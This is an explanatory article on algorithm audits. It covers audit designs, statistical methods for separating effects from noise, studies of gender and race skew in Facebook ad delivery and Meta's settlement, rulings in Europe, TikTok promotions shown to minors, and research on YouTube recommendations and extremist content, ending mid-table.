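# Algorithm audits and the monitoring of deployed systems

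## What an algorithm audit is and why live systems are hard to observe

An algorithm audit is a planned test of an automated system's behavior to find out whether it harms people, misleads them or breaks a rule. Most audits examine systems that people encounter every day, such as search engines, social media feeds, advertising systems, hiring tools and, more recently, chatbots. Academics, journalists and campaign groups developed the method, and regulators now want to use it. Auditors rarely see a company's code or records, so they give the system inputs, such as searches or clicks, record what comes back, and look for patterns across many trials.

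*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example. In 2012 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for her own name and found an advertisement with the headline "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record. She then collected the advertisements that Google showed for more than 2,000 real names, and found they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for names more likely to belong to Black people. Sweeney could prove this pattern from outside the system, but she could not determine its cause without records she did not have. The advertiser might have targeted those names on purpose. Or it might have supplied several wordings and let Google's software pick whichever drew the most clicks, in which case the bias came from the people clicking.

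An audit is a single test, while monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use. The two can be hard to tell apart. In *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms*, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) warned British legislators that some audit methods might legally count as monitoring, and that a regulator would need explicit powers to use them.

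Companies also test their own systems, usually with A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to two groups of users and compare the reactions. Metaxa and colleagues point out that an audit, unlike an A/B test, studies the system rather than the user. Audits also differ from engineers' test suites, in which each case passes or fails, because discrimination of the kind Sweeney found shows up only across many cases. Auditors work from outside the company, often without its consent.

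The comparison with financial auditing is misleading because an accountant checks a client's books against agreed standards, and no such standards existed for algorithms when researchers borrowed the word "audit". An auditor who showed that a search engine favoured one kind of result still had to argue that it should not do so.

### From landlords to platforms

The term "audit" came from the social sciences. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords. These studies use paired testing, in which two applicants who match in everything relevant except race ask for the same home, and researchers compare the answers over many pairs. Researchers later did the same with job applications. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés,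 and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Résumés allow a closer match than live testers because they can be identical apart from the name. Testers always differ in other ways, and one who expects a landlord to be hostile may provoke that hostility.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), a conference paper with the same title as the later survey, proposed applying the method to internet platforms. It opened with SABRE, the flight booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. The airline's staff had noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to put American's flights first, a practice they called "screen science". The company's president told Congress that favouring its own flights was the reason it built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics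 Board ordered the operators of booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

Internet platforms in 2014 guarded their algorithms as trade secrets, so researchers turned to testing them from outside. This was more confrontational than testing landlords, because an algorithm audit usually targets one company, whereas a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across hundreds of landlords without singling any out. Sandvig and colleagues expected the companies to fight back. They also found it ironic that research ethics had allowed housing testers to lie to honest landlords and waste their time for the public good, while the same test by computer, which barely burdens a platform, risked breaking US computer-misuse law.

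### Five ways to look at a system

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs, which differ in where the auditor stands between the platform and its users.

In a code audit, the auditor obtains the program itself. This comes closest to white-box access, the ability to inspect a system's internals, such as a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and activations (the values it computes as it runs). The other designs have at best black-box access, in which the auditor can only give the system inputs and see its outputs. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading the code would get an auditor very far. No programmer writes a line instructing the system to treat Black users worse. Discrimination can arise from the code and the data together, so even an auditor who has the code may have to run data through it and observe the results. The discussion site Reddit had published its ranking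 code, except for a part it kept secret to frustrate spammers, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what the published part did. The question of how much access an auditor needs has become more pressing with modern AI models.

In what Sandvig and colleagues called a noninvasive user audit, the auditor surveys users about what they saw on a platform, without interacting with the platform. The auditor chooses the people and the questions and controls nothing else. Memory is poor evidence. Other survey research that compared what people reported with what they did has found error rates as high as 50%. Even accurate answers may not explain why users saw different things. If poorer users report worse search results, the search engine may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. Sandvig and colleagues suggested replacing memory with screenshots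 or browser plug-ins. Researchers now use the term data donation when real users voluntarily pass on what a platform showed them.

Scraping is the automated collection of what a website or app displays. The auditor controls the queries and can send thousands of them, which suits descriptive questions, such as how often a search returns a certain outlet. But a plain scraper has no user history or social connections, so it cannot show what a platform serves to people who have them. Scrapers also break easily, and the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that a small change to a page's layout can stop one working. The Institute treated collection through an API, a channel that the platform provides for other people's programs, as a separate design. An API is easier for the auditor to use, but a public one may not include the data the auditor wants.

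Sock puppets are accounts that researchers run, usually with software, to imitate users. This method is the closest to the résumé study, because the auditor decides what each account claims to be and everything it does, and can make two accounts differ in a single respect. However, the auditor cannot see how real users behave. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) note in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that every puppet relies on assumptions about how people act, and that a platform might detect puppets and treat them differently. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) runs AI agents as sock puppets to try to separate the effect of who a user is from the effect of what the user does.

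In a crowdsourced audit, auditors hire people or recruit volunteers to carry out set tasks and report the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because paid people are unlikely to break platforms' rules against bots. But auditors do not control the participants, and *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) identifies this lack of isolation as the design's weakness, since factors other than the one being tested may influence participants.

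Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 published audits. He excluded user surveys because they study people's experience rather than the machine's behaviour, and he added a method he called the carrier puppet, in which an impersonated user's actions reach real people. For example, an auditor might buy a genuine job advertisement to see whom a platform shows it to. The job-seekers who see the advertisement are then part of the experiment, whether or not they know it. Scraping was the most common method, used in 30 studies, followed by crowdsourcing in 16 and sock puppets in 12. Only four studies audited code, and three used carrier puppets.

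### A moving target

Personalisation, the practice of giving different users different results based on data about them, leaves an auditor with no standard output to inspect. A landlord in 1975 gave one answer to one applicant, but a modern feed differs from user to user and from hour to hour, so the same page may never appear twice.

The content that an algorithm ranks also changes. A ranking system can only choose from what people have posted, and Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) point out in *WEIRD Audits?* that the same algorithm will therefore return different results in different countries and languages. Its results will also change from one week to the next.

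Two users who are alike in every way may also see different versions of a platform because the company is running an A/B test. Large search engines can return different results for the same query because they answer from many data centres, whose copies of the index do not always match.

Drift is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves, and companies often change their systems without announcing it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters. It describes an attempt to repeat earlier sock puppet studies of TikTok's main feed, the "For You" page. The work took about nine person-months. The code from one study lacked essential parts, and the link to another study's code was broken. The puppets in the older study had followed a sports event held that year, which was of no use more than three years later. About one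 video in four was now an advertisement, and TikTok banned 20 of the accounts during or after the audit.

Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time shaped the feed most, whereas the older studies had found that following a creator did. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or it may never have registered many of the puppets' likes and follows. The team discovered the second possibility by using the right of access in EU data protection law to request the data TikTok held on the puppets. For most accounts, the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts had the same problem when they used the website instead of the phone app. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists poor reproducibility and short-lived findings among the general weaknesses of current audits.

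The last difficulty is that users and the system shape each other. A feed responds to what a person watches, and the person can only watch what the feed offers. An auditor's sock puppet account also changes the feed it is measuring, because even scrolling past a video is a signal to the system. People who make content influence the system too. In 2012 a group of YouTube uploaders found that they could get views by marking their videos as "responses" to popular news clips and putting their cleavage in the preview image. If YouTube then recommended those videos to people who had been watching the news, as Sandvig and colleagues supposed, no one at the company intended it.

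### Separating an effect from noise

Auditors deal with much of this by setting up two identical accounts and having them do the same things at the same moment. Any difference between the two accounts' results must be noise, which gives the auditor a baseline for judging every other difference.

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, the extended version of a 2013 paper, worked this out for search engines. To test whether gender affected results they created four accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account as the twin. To compare two lists they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results on both lists by the number of distinct results on either:

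J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 when the lists hold the same items and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose an auditor gives account A a long history of reading one party's news and gives account B none. Both run the same search and get ten results each, seven of which appear on both lists. That makes 10 + 10 − 7 = 13 distinct results, so the Jaccard similarity J, which is the number of shared results divided by the number of distinct results, is 7/13, or 0.54. The auditor also runs the search from a third account set up identically to B, and it shares nine of its ten results with B. For this pair, J = 9/11, or 0.82, so noise alone puts identical accounts 0.18 short of a perfect match. Only the gap between the two figures, 0.82 − 0.54 = 0.28, is evidence that the reading history had an effect. Noise varies from pair to pair, so one identical pair is a weak baseline, and a careful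 auditor repeats the whole exercise many times.

The Jaccard index ignores the order of results, which matters a great deal in search. When Hannák and colleagues ran two identical browsers side by side on Google, the results had a Jaccard index of 0.998, but their agreement in order was only 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

They also removed as much noise as they could. They ran the searches from all accounts at the same time, from neighbouring internet addresses, and sent them to the same data centre. They had found that one query affected Google's results for the next. For example, a search for the clothing chain "urban outfitters" after one for "hawaii" brought up the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect was gone after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches.

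With this setup, they measured what 200 paid volunteers saw on Google, comparing each volunteer's results with those of two fresh accounts that ran the same search at the same time. On average, 11.7% of results differed beyond the noise. For 100 volunteers on Bing, the figure was 15.8%. When they created their own accounts to find the cause, only being logged in and the user's location made a measurable difference; age, gender and search history did not. The measurements date from 2012 and 2013, and the researchers warned that they might not hold for long. The results eased fears at the time that search engines were trapping people in "filter bubbles", and most of the later search audits in Bandy's review also found little evidence of such bubbles.

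Social media feeds are far noisier. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags on videos shown to TikTok accounts that behaved identically, and found an average similarity of 10 to 11%, with individual pairs ranging from 2% to 28%. They contrast this with 35% in the earlier study. When the overlap is this low, an auditor learns almost nothing from counting shared items, and it makes more sense to measure how much of each feed is about a given subject.

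Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did this with more exact twins. They recorded the data that the TikTok app sent to the company's servers as one account watched videos, changed it so that it seemed to come from a new account, and sent it again. The new account acquired the original's viewing history without having watched anything. Four such copies of an account that liked cooking videos then received about the same share of cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. The feeds had similar kinds of videos but were not identical, because TikTok's selection is partly random.

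Auditors can answer "what if" questions by copying an account and having each copy behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "Not Interested". The button, which TikTok places inside a menu, clearly works. But in five of fifteen further runs with cooking, fitness and sports betting, skipping did as well as the button, so an auditor who had stopped after one run could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

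### What auditors have studied

Auditors have studied a narrow range of systems. Urman and colleagues reviewed 176 audits of public online platforms, published up to the end of 2024. Google Search featured in 67 of them and YouTube in 31. TikTok, with over a billion monthly users, featured in five, and Instagram in two. A hundred studies covered the United States, and 24 covered Germany, the next most studied country. Of the 175 studies in which language mattered, 132 covered English, five covered Mandarin Chinese and none covered Hindi. The review's title uses "WEIRD", a psychology term for samples that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

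Lack of access cannot explain the skew, since anyone can open these platforms from almost anywhere. The skew matters because, if much of what an algorithm returns depends on the pool of content, finding no problem in English is weak evidence that there is none in Kyrgyz, and a company that moderates well in one language may moderate badly in another. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a recent exception, used sock puppets that browsed YouTube in Kyrgyz from machines in Kyrgyzstan. The researchers used each puppet only once so that no history carried over.

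Code audits are rare. Urman and colleagues found only one among 176 studies, and it examined news apps whose code was already open. Bandy found four because he also included systems that the public does not use directly, such as a New York City program for analysing DNA evidence. The large platforms keep their code closed, and work such as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) remains unusual.

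## Who is shown job and housing ads on Facebook

An auditor who cannot see Facebook's code can still buy ads there, and Facebook tells every buyer how many men and women saw their ads. Researchers have used this to study how the company's software chooses an audience. They register as ordinary advertisers, run two or more ads at the same time with the same budget and target audience, and compare who saw each one. The time of day, the mix of people online and the competition from other advertisers affect all the ads alike, so a difference between the audiences should come from how the platform treated the ads. Bandy called this design a carrier puppet. It needs no fake users or scraping, so it avoids most of the legal risks of those methods.

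US law forbids discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that they could buy housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by removing age, gender and postcode from the targeting options for these three kinds of ad. But targeting only determines who may see an ad. The platform then chooses which of those people to show it to, a step known as ad delivery. When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of discriminating through its delivery system, the company replied that the department had "no evidence".

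Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, went looking for some. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads.

### How neutral targeting produces an unequal audience

Whenever Facebook has room to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers targeting that person. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also weighs how likely the person is to click and its own estimate of the ad's quality.

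Suppose an employer bids $2 a click, and Facebook's software predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 4 cents each time a man sees it and 2 cents each time a woman does. If a rival ad is worth 3 cents for everyone, the employer wins only the auctions to reach men, even though it asked to reach both men and women. Real auctions are more complicated, but a modest difference in predicted click rates can still lead to a large difference in who sees the ad.

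An ad's budget alone can also affect whether more men or women see it. Ali and colleagues ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. This fits an earlier suggestion that advertisers compete harder to reach women, so a low-budget ad loses more of the auctions to reach them.

The researchers then fixed the budget and varied the content. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience more than 90% female. Most of the effect came from the picture. To test whether users' reactions were responsible, the researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image data. In a run aimed at all US adults, the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached an audience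 about 60% male, compared with about 45% for those of stereotypically female subjects. Users could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the pictures automatically and choosing viewers on that basis.

Measuring race took more work because Facebook does not report it. However, Facebook does report the region where people saw an ad, and North Carolina publishes voter records that include race. Ali and colleagues uploaded a list of white voters from one group of regions, which included Raleigh, and Black voters from another, which included Charlotte. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. They could not classify the roughly 10% of views that fell outside the chosen regions.

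Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The audience for housing ads also varied by race, from 51% to over 72% Black depending on the property.

The result on race is more secure for the housing ads than for the job ads. People in Charlotte might want different things from people in Raleigh, and this regional difference could look like a racial one. The team ruled this out for the housing ads by repeating each ad with the regions swapped, but they ran the job ads on an unswapped list. The experiments established that an advertiser can ask for a balanced audience and not get one. They can't show how employers' and landlords' own ads fare, because the researchers measured only the ads they had written themselves.

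### The objection from qualifications

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differed in gender balance. The pairing controlled for differences in qualifications, which a platform could cite to defend a skewed audience. US employment law allows preferences based on genuine occupational requirements, so if more men than women on the platform were qualified for lumber work, showing a lumber job ad mostly to men might be lawful.

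The researchers' first pair of ads sought delivery drivers for the pizza chain Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and the grocery service Instacart, where more than half were women. Anyone able to do one job could do the other. The second pair advertised software engineering jobs at Nvidia and at Netflix, where women held a larger share of technical jobs. The third advertised sales jobs at a car dealership and a jeweller's. If the software went only by qualifications, the audiences for the two ads in each pair should have had about the same share of women. They ran every pair three times, on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

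To decide whether two shares differ by more than chance, they used the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and p is the share of women in both audiences combined. Suppose each ad has 2,000 viewers, and women make up 60% of one audience and 50% of the other. Then p is 0.55, the denominator is 0.0157, and z = 0.10/0.0157 = 6.4. If the true shares were equal, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty, so 6.4 is very strong evidence of a difference.

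The test assumes a large sample of independent observations. Auditors can easily buy enough ads to get a large sample, but only the platform can confirm that the observations are independent. Imana and colleagues counted views, which may not be independent because one person can view an ad repeatedly. If each viewer in the example had seen the ad four times, the 2,000 views would represent 500 people and z would drop to 3.2. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by counting people. However, they compared eleven jobs two at a time, which takes 55 tests, and some of those may come out positive by chance. They therefore required a much smaller probability of error from each test, and most of the differences were still significant.

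On Facebook, all nine trials showed a significant skew toward the makeup of the employer's existing workforce. In the sales trials, z was 11 or more. Repeat views could not plausibly explain a skew that large, since Facebook would have had to show each person the ad more than 30 times in a day. The skew shrank when Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible rather than those most likely to apply, but at least two of the three trials for each job still showed it. This affects who is to blame, because a platform can say that an advertiser who asks for likely applicants has asked for the skew, but it can't say this about an advertiser who asks for the widest audience.

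LinkedIn showed no significant skew in eight of nine trials, and the ninth barely crossed the threshold for significance. This is good evidence against a skew as large as Facebook's, but weaker evidence that there was none. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the team inferred it from their county, and LinkedIn withholds counties with very few viewers. In one set of trials, this removed between 31% and 44% of views. Women made up 49% of the identified views for Domino's in that set and 54% for Instacart, but with samples this small, the five-point gap could be due to chance (z = 1.6).

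The pairing also leaves one possible explanation, which is that Facebook's software predicted, perhaps correctly, that women were more likely to click on the Instacart ad. But being likely to click on an ad is not a qualification for driving a van. The experiments cost almost $5,000, which limits how often outsiders can repeat them.

### The settlement and the company that checks it

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, for discrimination in housing ads, and settled the case within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary, the penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. More importantly, Meta agreed to stop using a tool that found housing advertisers new audiences resembling people they already knew, and to build a system to correct how housing ads were delivered.

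Meta named it the Variance Reduction System (VRS). *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. For each housing ad, Meta takes the people the advertiser targeted and calculates each group's share of all the ad views among them in the past 30 days. It compares this with each group's share of the housing ad's views. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each account for 50% of the general views, but men get 40% and women 60% of the views of this ad, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to match the general split. Users state their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surname and postcode.

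When the variance is too high, VRS changes the ad's bids. Facebook's auction ranks ads by this formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that can raise or lower it. In the earlier example, the employer's ad was worth 2 cents for a woman and lost to a rival ad worth 3 cents. Multiplying the bid by 1.6 raises it to 3.2 cents, so the ad wins. But the advertiser now bids more to reach her and never learns that the bid has changed.

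In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets. By the end of that year, the variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads, and the variance by estimated race had to be 10% or less for 81.0%. These figures apply to ads with at least 1,000 views. A court was to supervise the agreement until 27 June 2026, and an outside firm, Guidehouse, was to verify the results.

Meta proposed Guidehouse, with the department's consent, and pays it. Every four months Meta sends it totals for each ad, and Guidehouse redoes the arithmetic and compares the results with the targets. In principle it could demand more, because Meta had to provide any information needed for verification and the court could settle disputes. But according to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse has no direct access to Meta's internal data and runs no ads of its own, so it has little ability to check whether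 the totals are right. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024.

Imana and colleagues ran the missing test by comparing ads with and without VRS. They could not run housing ads without it, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them. Instead, they ran ads for other things, such as a hair product and golf, twice each, once declared correctly and once declared as housing, which switched VRS on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The variance by sex was already under 5% without VRS for 15 of 18 ads, so there was little to correct.

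One step in the analysis is partly circular, because the researchers did not know Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS on. Those ads were therefore bound to be close to that estimate. Still, the system clearly moved the audiences of very different ads towards a similar racial mix, as intended.

For the same money, ads with VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, so the audience became more equal without either group gaining. The researchers tried another method, based on splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than VRS did. They concluded that the loss of reach came from Meta's design and was not a necessary result of making ad delivery fairer.

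The settlement's measure counts views rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every ad the same weight, however many views the ad gets. The race target lets 19% of ads fall short, and in a sample of political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. They did not find that Meta had exploited either gap, but Guidehouse's calculations would not show it if Meta had.

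Meta had voluntarily extended its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to job and credit ads, where no legal target applies. The researchers declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, a job ad and a credit ad in turn. When it was declared as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its viewers were Black. For the job and credit versions, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without any correction.

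### Rulings in 2025

The settlement covered only housing, and campaigners have since brought complaints about other kinds of ads to other authorities. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. The court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July, the group's lawyers reported in the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether the allegation is true. The case rests on local discrimination and consumer law. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, argues that such laws matter more now that the federal government is retreating from civil rights enforcement.

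In Europe, paired ads have led to findings against Meta. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook ads for real vacancies, using gender-neutral words and pictures. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics and electricians mainly to men, and those for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated against Dutch users on the basis of sex. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute accepted that the test ads established a presumption of discrimination. In European equal-treatment law, such a presumption shifts the burden of proof to the accused, which helps auditors who can show a pattern but cannot see its cause. The Institute also held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination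 in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

Meta argued that the Dutch body had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the women's rights group that brought the complaint, said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Agency, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with age, location and interests. The complainants' tests had also shown differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

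On 10 October 2025, France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, found that Facebook's system for showing job ads treated users differently by gender and that this was indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it was doing, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

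### Advertising that the law does not count

In all these cases, someone had paid the platform to show an ad. In much social media advertising, a company instead pays a popular user to praise its product in an ordinary video. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, bans them from using profiles of minors' interests to show them ads. But it defines an ad as something the platform is paid to promote, so the ban does not cover these videos. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, the 2026 audit of TikTok, examined the advertising that this definition leaves out.

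The researchers paired users instead of ads. Each pair of sock puppets had a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The researchers gave TikTok the puppets' ages only through each account's date of birth. In December 2025 the puppets browsed from German internet addresses for an hour a day over ten days, watching and liking videos that matched their interest and skipping the rest. An AI model then sorted the 7,095 videos into formal ads, promotions labelled by the creator, unlabelled promotions, and everything else. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model on about nine in ten videos.

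The three minors saw 265 ads and promotions. Only 28 were formal ads. The other 237 fell outside the DSA's definition, and 223 of them had no label. The three adults saw 515 formal ads, so TikTok appears to restrict the formal ads it shows minors. The formal ads that minors saw did not consistently match their interests, though 28 ads are too few to be conclusive.

Of the 237 promotions, however, 217 matched the minor's interest. To measure how far this went beyond coincidence, the researchers compared the share of each minor's promotions that matched their interest with the share on the same subject shown to the other two minors. For the beauty account, 92% of promotions were about beauty, against 6% for the others, a gap of 86 percentage points. The gaps for the three minors ranged from 84 to 93 points, compared with 10 to 16 points for formal ads shown to adults, whom TikTok may lawfully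 profile.

That comparison is between two different systems. TikTok's feed gives people who like beauty videos more beauty videos, and many of those contain promotions, so a strong match would appear even if TikTok ignored whether a video was commercial. The adults' promotions matched their interests nearly as well, with gaps of 60 to 87 points. The researchers also applied the two-proportion test to these figures, but its tiny error probabilities overstate the certainty because the observations were far from independent. Each feed came from a single account, and each video the puppet watched influenced the next.

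The legal gap remains. A 16-year-old interested in beauty received a stream of beauty promotions based on a record of her behaviour, and the ban on profiling did not apply to them. The researchers want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, and to make platforms find and label promotions that creators have not declared. At present TikTok only has to offer creators a labelling tool. The DSA also requires TikTok to keep a public archive of ads, but the archive includes these promotions only if the creator has used the tool.

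## Whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme videos

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics feared a "rabbit hole" in which a person watches a mildly political video, YouTube suggests a slightly more extreme one, and after enough clicks the person is watching white nationalists. YouTube's recommendations fill its homepage and a sidebar next to each video, and the top one in the sidebar, marked "up next", can play automatically when the video ends. The company attributes 70% of viewing time to its recommendations.

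The rival explanation is that people who want extreme videos look for them and would find them without recommendations. If the critics are right, YouTube should fix its recommender system, the software that chooses the suggestions. If people seek the videos out, a better recommender would change little, and YouTube's decisions about which channels to host and share advertising money with would matter more.

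An auditor can't settle this by looking at what YouTube recommends, because the recommendations depend on what the person has already watched. A man whose homepage is full of far-right videos may have come from a far-right website and watched a dozen such videos, leading the system to recommend more. Or the system may have recommended the first one unprompted. His homepage would look the same either way. His viewing history doesn't help much, since it doesn't show what he would have watched without recommendations.

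Early research mostly blamed the recommender. *Systematic review*, a survey of studies of YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found seven studies of extremist videos, six of which implicated the system. But most of the early studies ignored personalisation. In 2019 YouTube also changed the system to recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that people were spending 50% less time watching such videos through recommendations. Outsiders cannot test that claim now because they cannot recreate the old YouTube.

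### What YouTube offers

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used about 100,000 sock puppets in the largest audit of YouTube's recommendations, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They gave each puppet one of five political positions, from very left to very right, by having it watch 100 videos of that slant for 30 seconds each. They recorded what then appeared on its homepage. Then they started the puppet on one of the training videos and had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

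To place a video on the political scale, they looked at who had shared it on Twitter, and counted how many prominent left-wing and right-wing figures those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, its slant is the difference divided by the total, 20/40, or +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. This lets researchers score individual videos, whereas most studies give every video on a channel the same score. But the score depends on who shares a video, not on its content, so a video that conservatives share to mock it would count as conservative.

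The homepages closely matched the puppets' training. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and a very-left video for 58.0% of the very-left ones. But for about one in six of the very-left puppets, it was a right-wing video.

The trails of "up next" videos gave weaker evidence of a rabbit hole. Along the trail, the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equivalent figure for very-left puppets went from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues considered these shifts too small to matter. But the measure covers only videos in the puppet's own category, so it would miss a centrist puppet's move into another category. The number of very-right videos offered to very-right puppets also grew by 37% along the trail, and there was no comparable growth for very-left puppets.

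The researchers then checked the trails against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier studies had classed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. None of these channels had featured in the training. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of puppets encountered at least one. Even a small share of recommendations can reach this many puppets. If each of 20 recommendations had an independent 2% chance of coming from such a channel, a third of puppets would encounter one (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). The lists were also broad, with channels labelled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" alongside those promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, so a puppet could encounter a "problematic" channel without encountering an extremist one.

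Haroon and colleagues concluded that the algorithm leans right, partly because their centrist puppets were recommended more right-leaning videos than centrist videos. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which reports an experiment with 360 bots, came to the opposite conclusion. The two studies sorted users into different political groups. Each of the 360 bots also had a new Google account, whereas Haroon's puppets browsed without logging in, and YouTube gives logged-in and logged-out viewers different recommendations. Because the results are so sensitive to the set-up, neither study is strong evidence of a general political bias.

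### What people watch

Other researchers studied real viewers, who do not click on whatever comes next. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Between 36% and 41% of visits to far-right and "anti-woke" videos came from outside YouTube, for example through a link on another website, and 36% to 39% came from another YouTube video. On average, people did not watch more radical content as the months passed or as a session went on, and those who watched it on YouTube tended to read similar material elsewhere. These findings suggest that viewers already had a taste for radical content when they came to YouTube. But the records contained only the pages people opened, so the researchers could not tell which videos YouTube had recommended and people had ignored.

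Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) closed that gap in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They paid 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations on it. The extension ran between July and December 2020 and let the researchers see both what YouTube offered each person and what that person chose. They looked for "extremist" channels and for "alternative" ones, a milder group that roughly corresponds to the "anti-woke" channels of the earlier study.

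Only 6.1% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched at least one from an alternative channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels and 93% of views of alternative ones. About half of the views came from links outside YouTube.

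Critics had never defined a rabbit hole precisely, so Chen and colleagues set four conditions and counted how many visits met them. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
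| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

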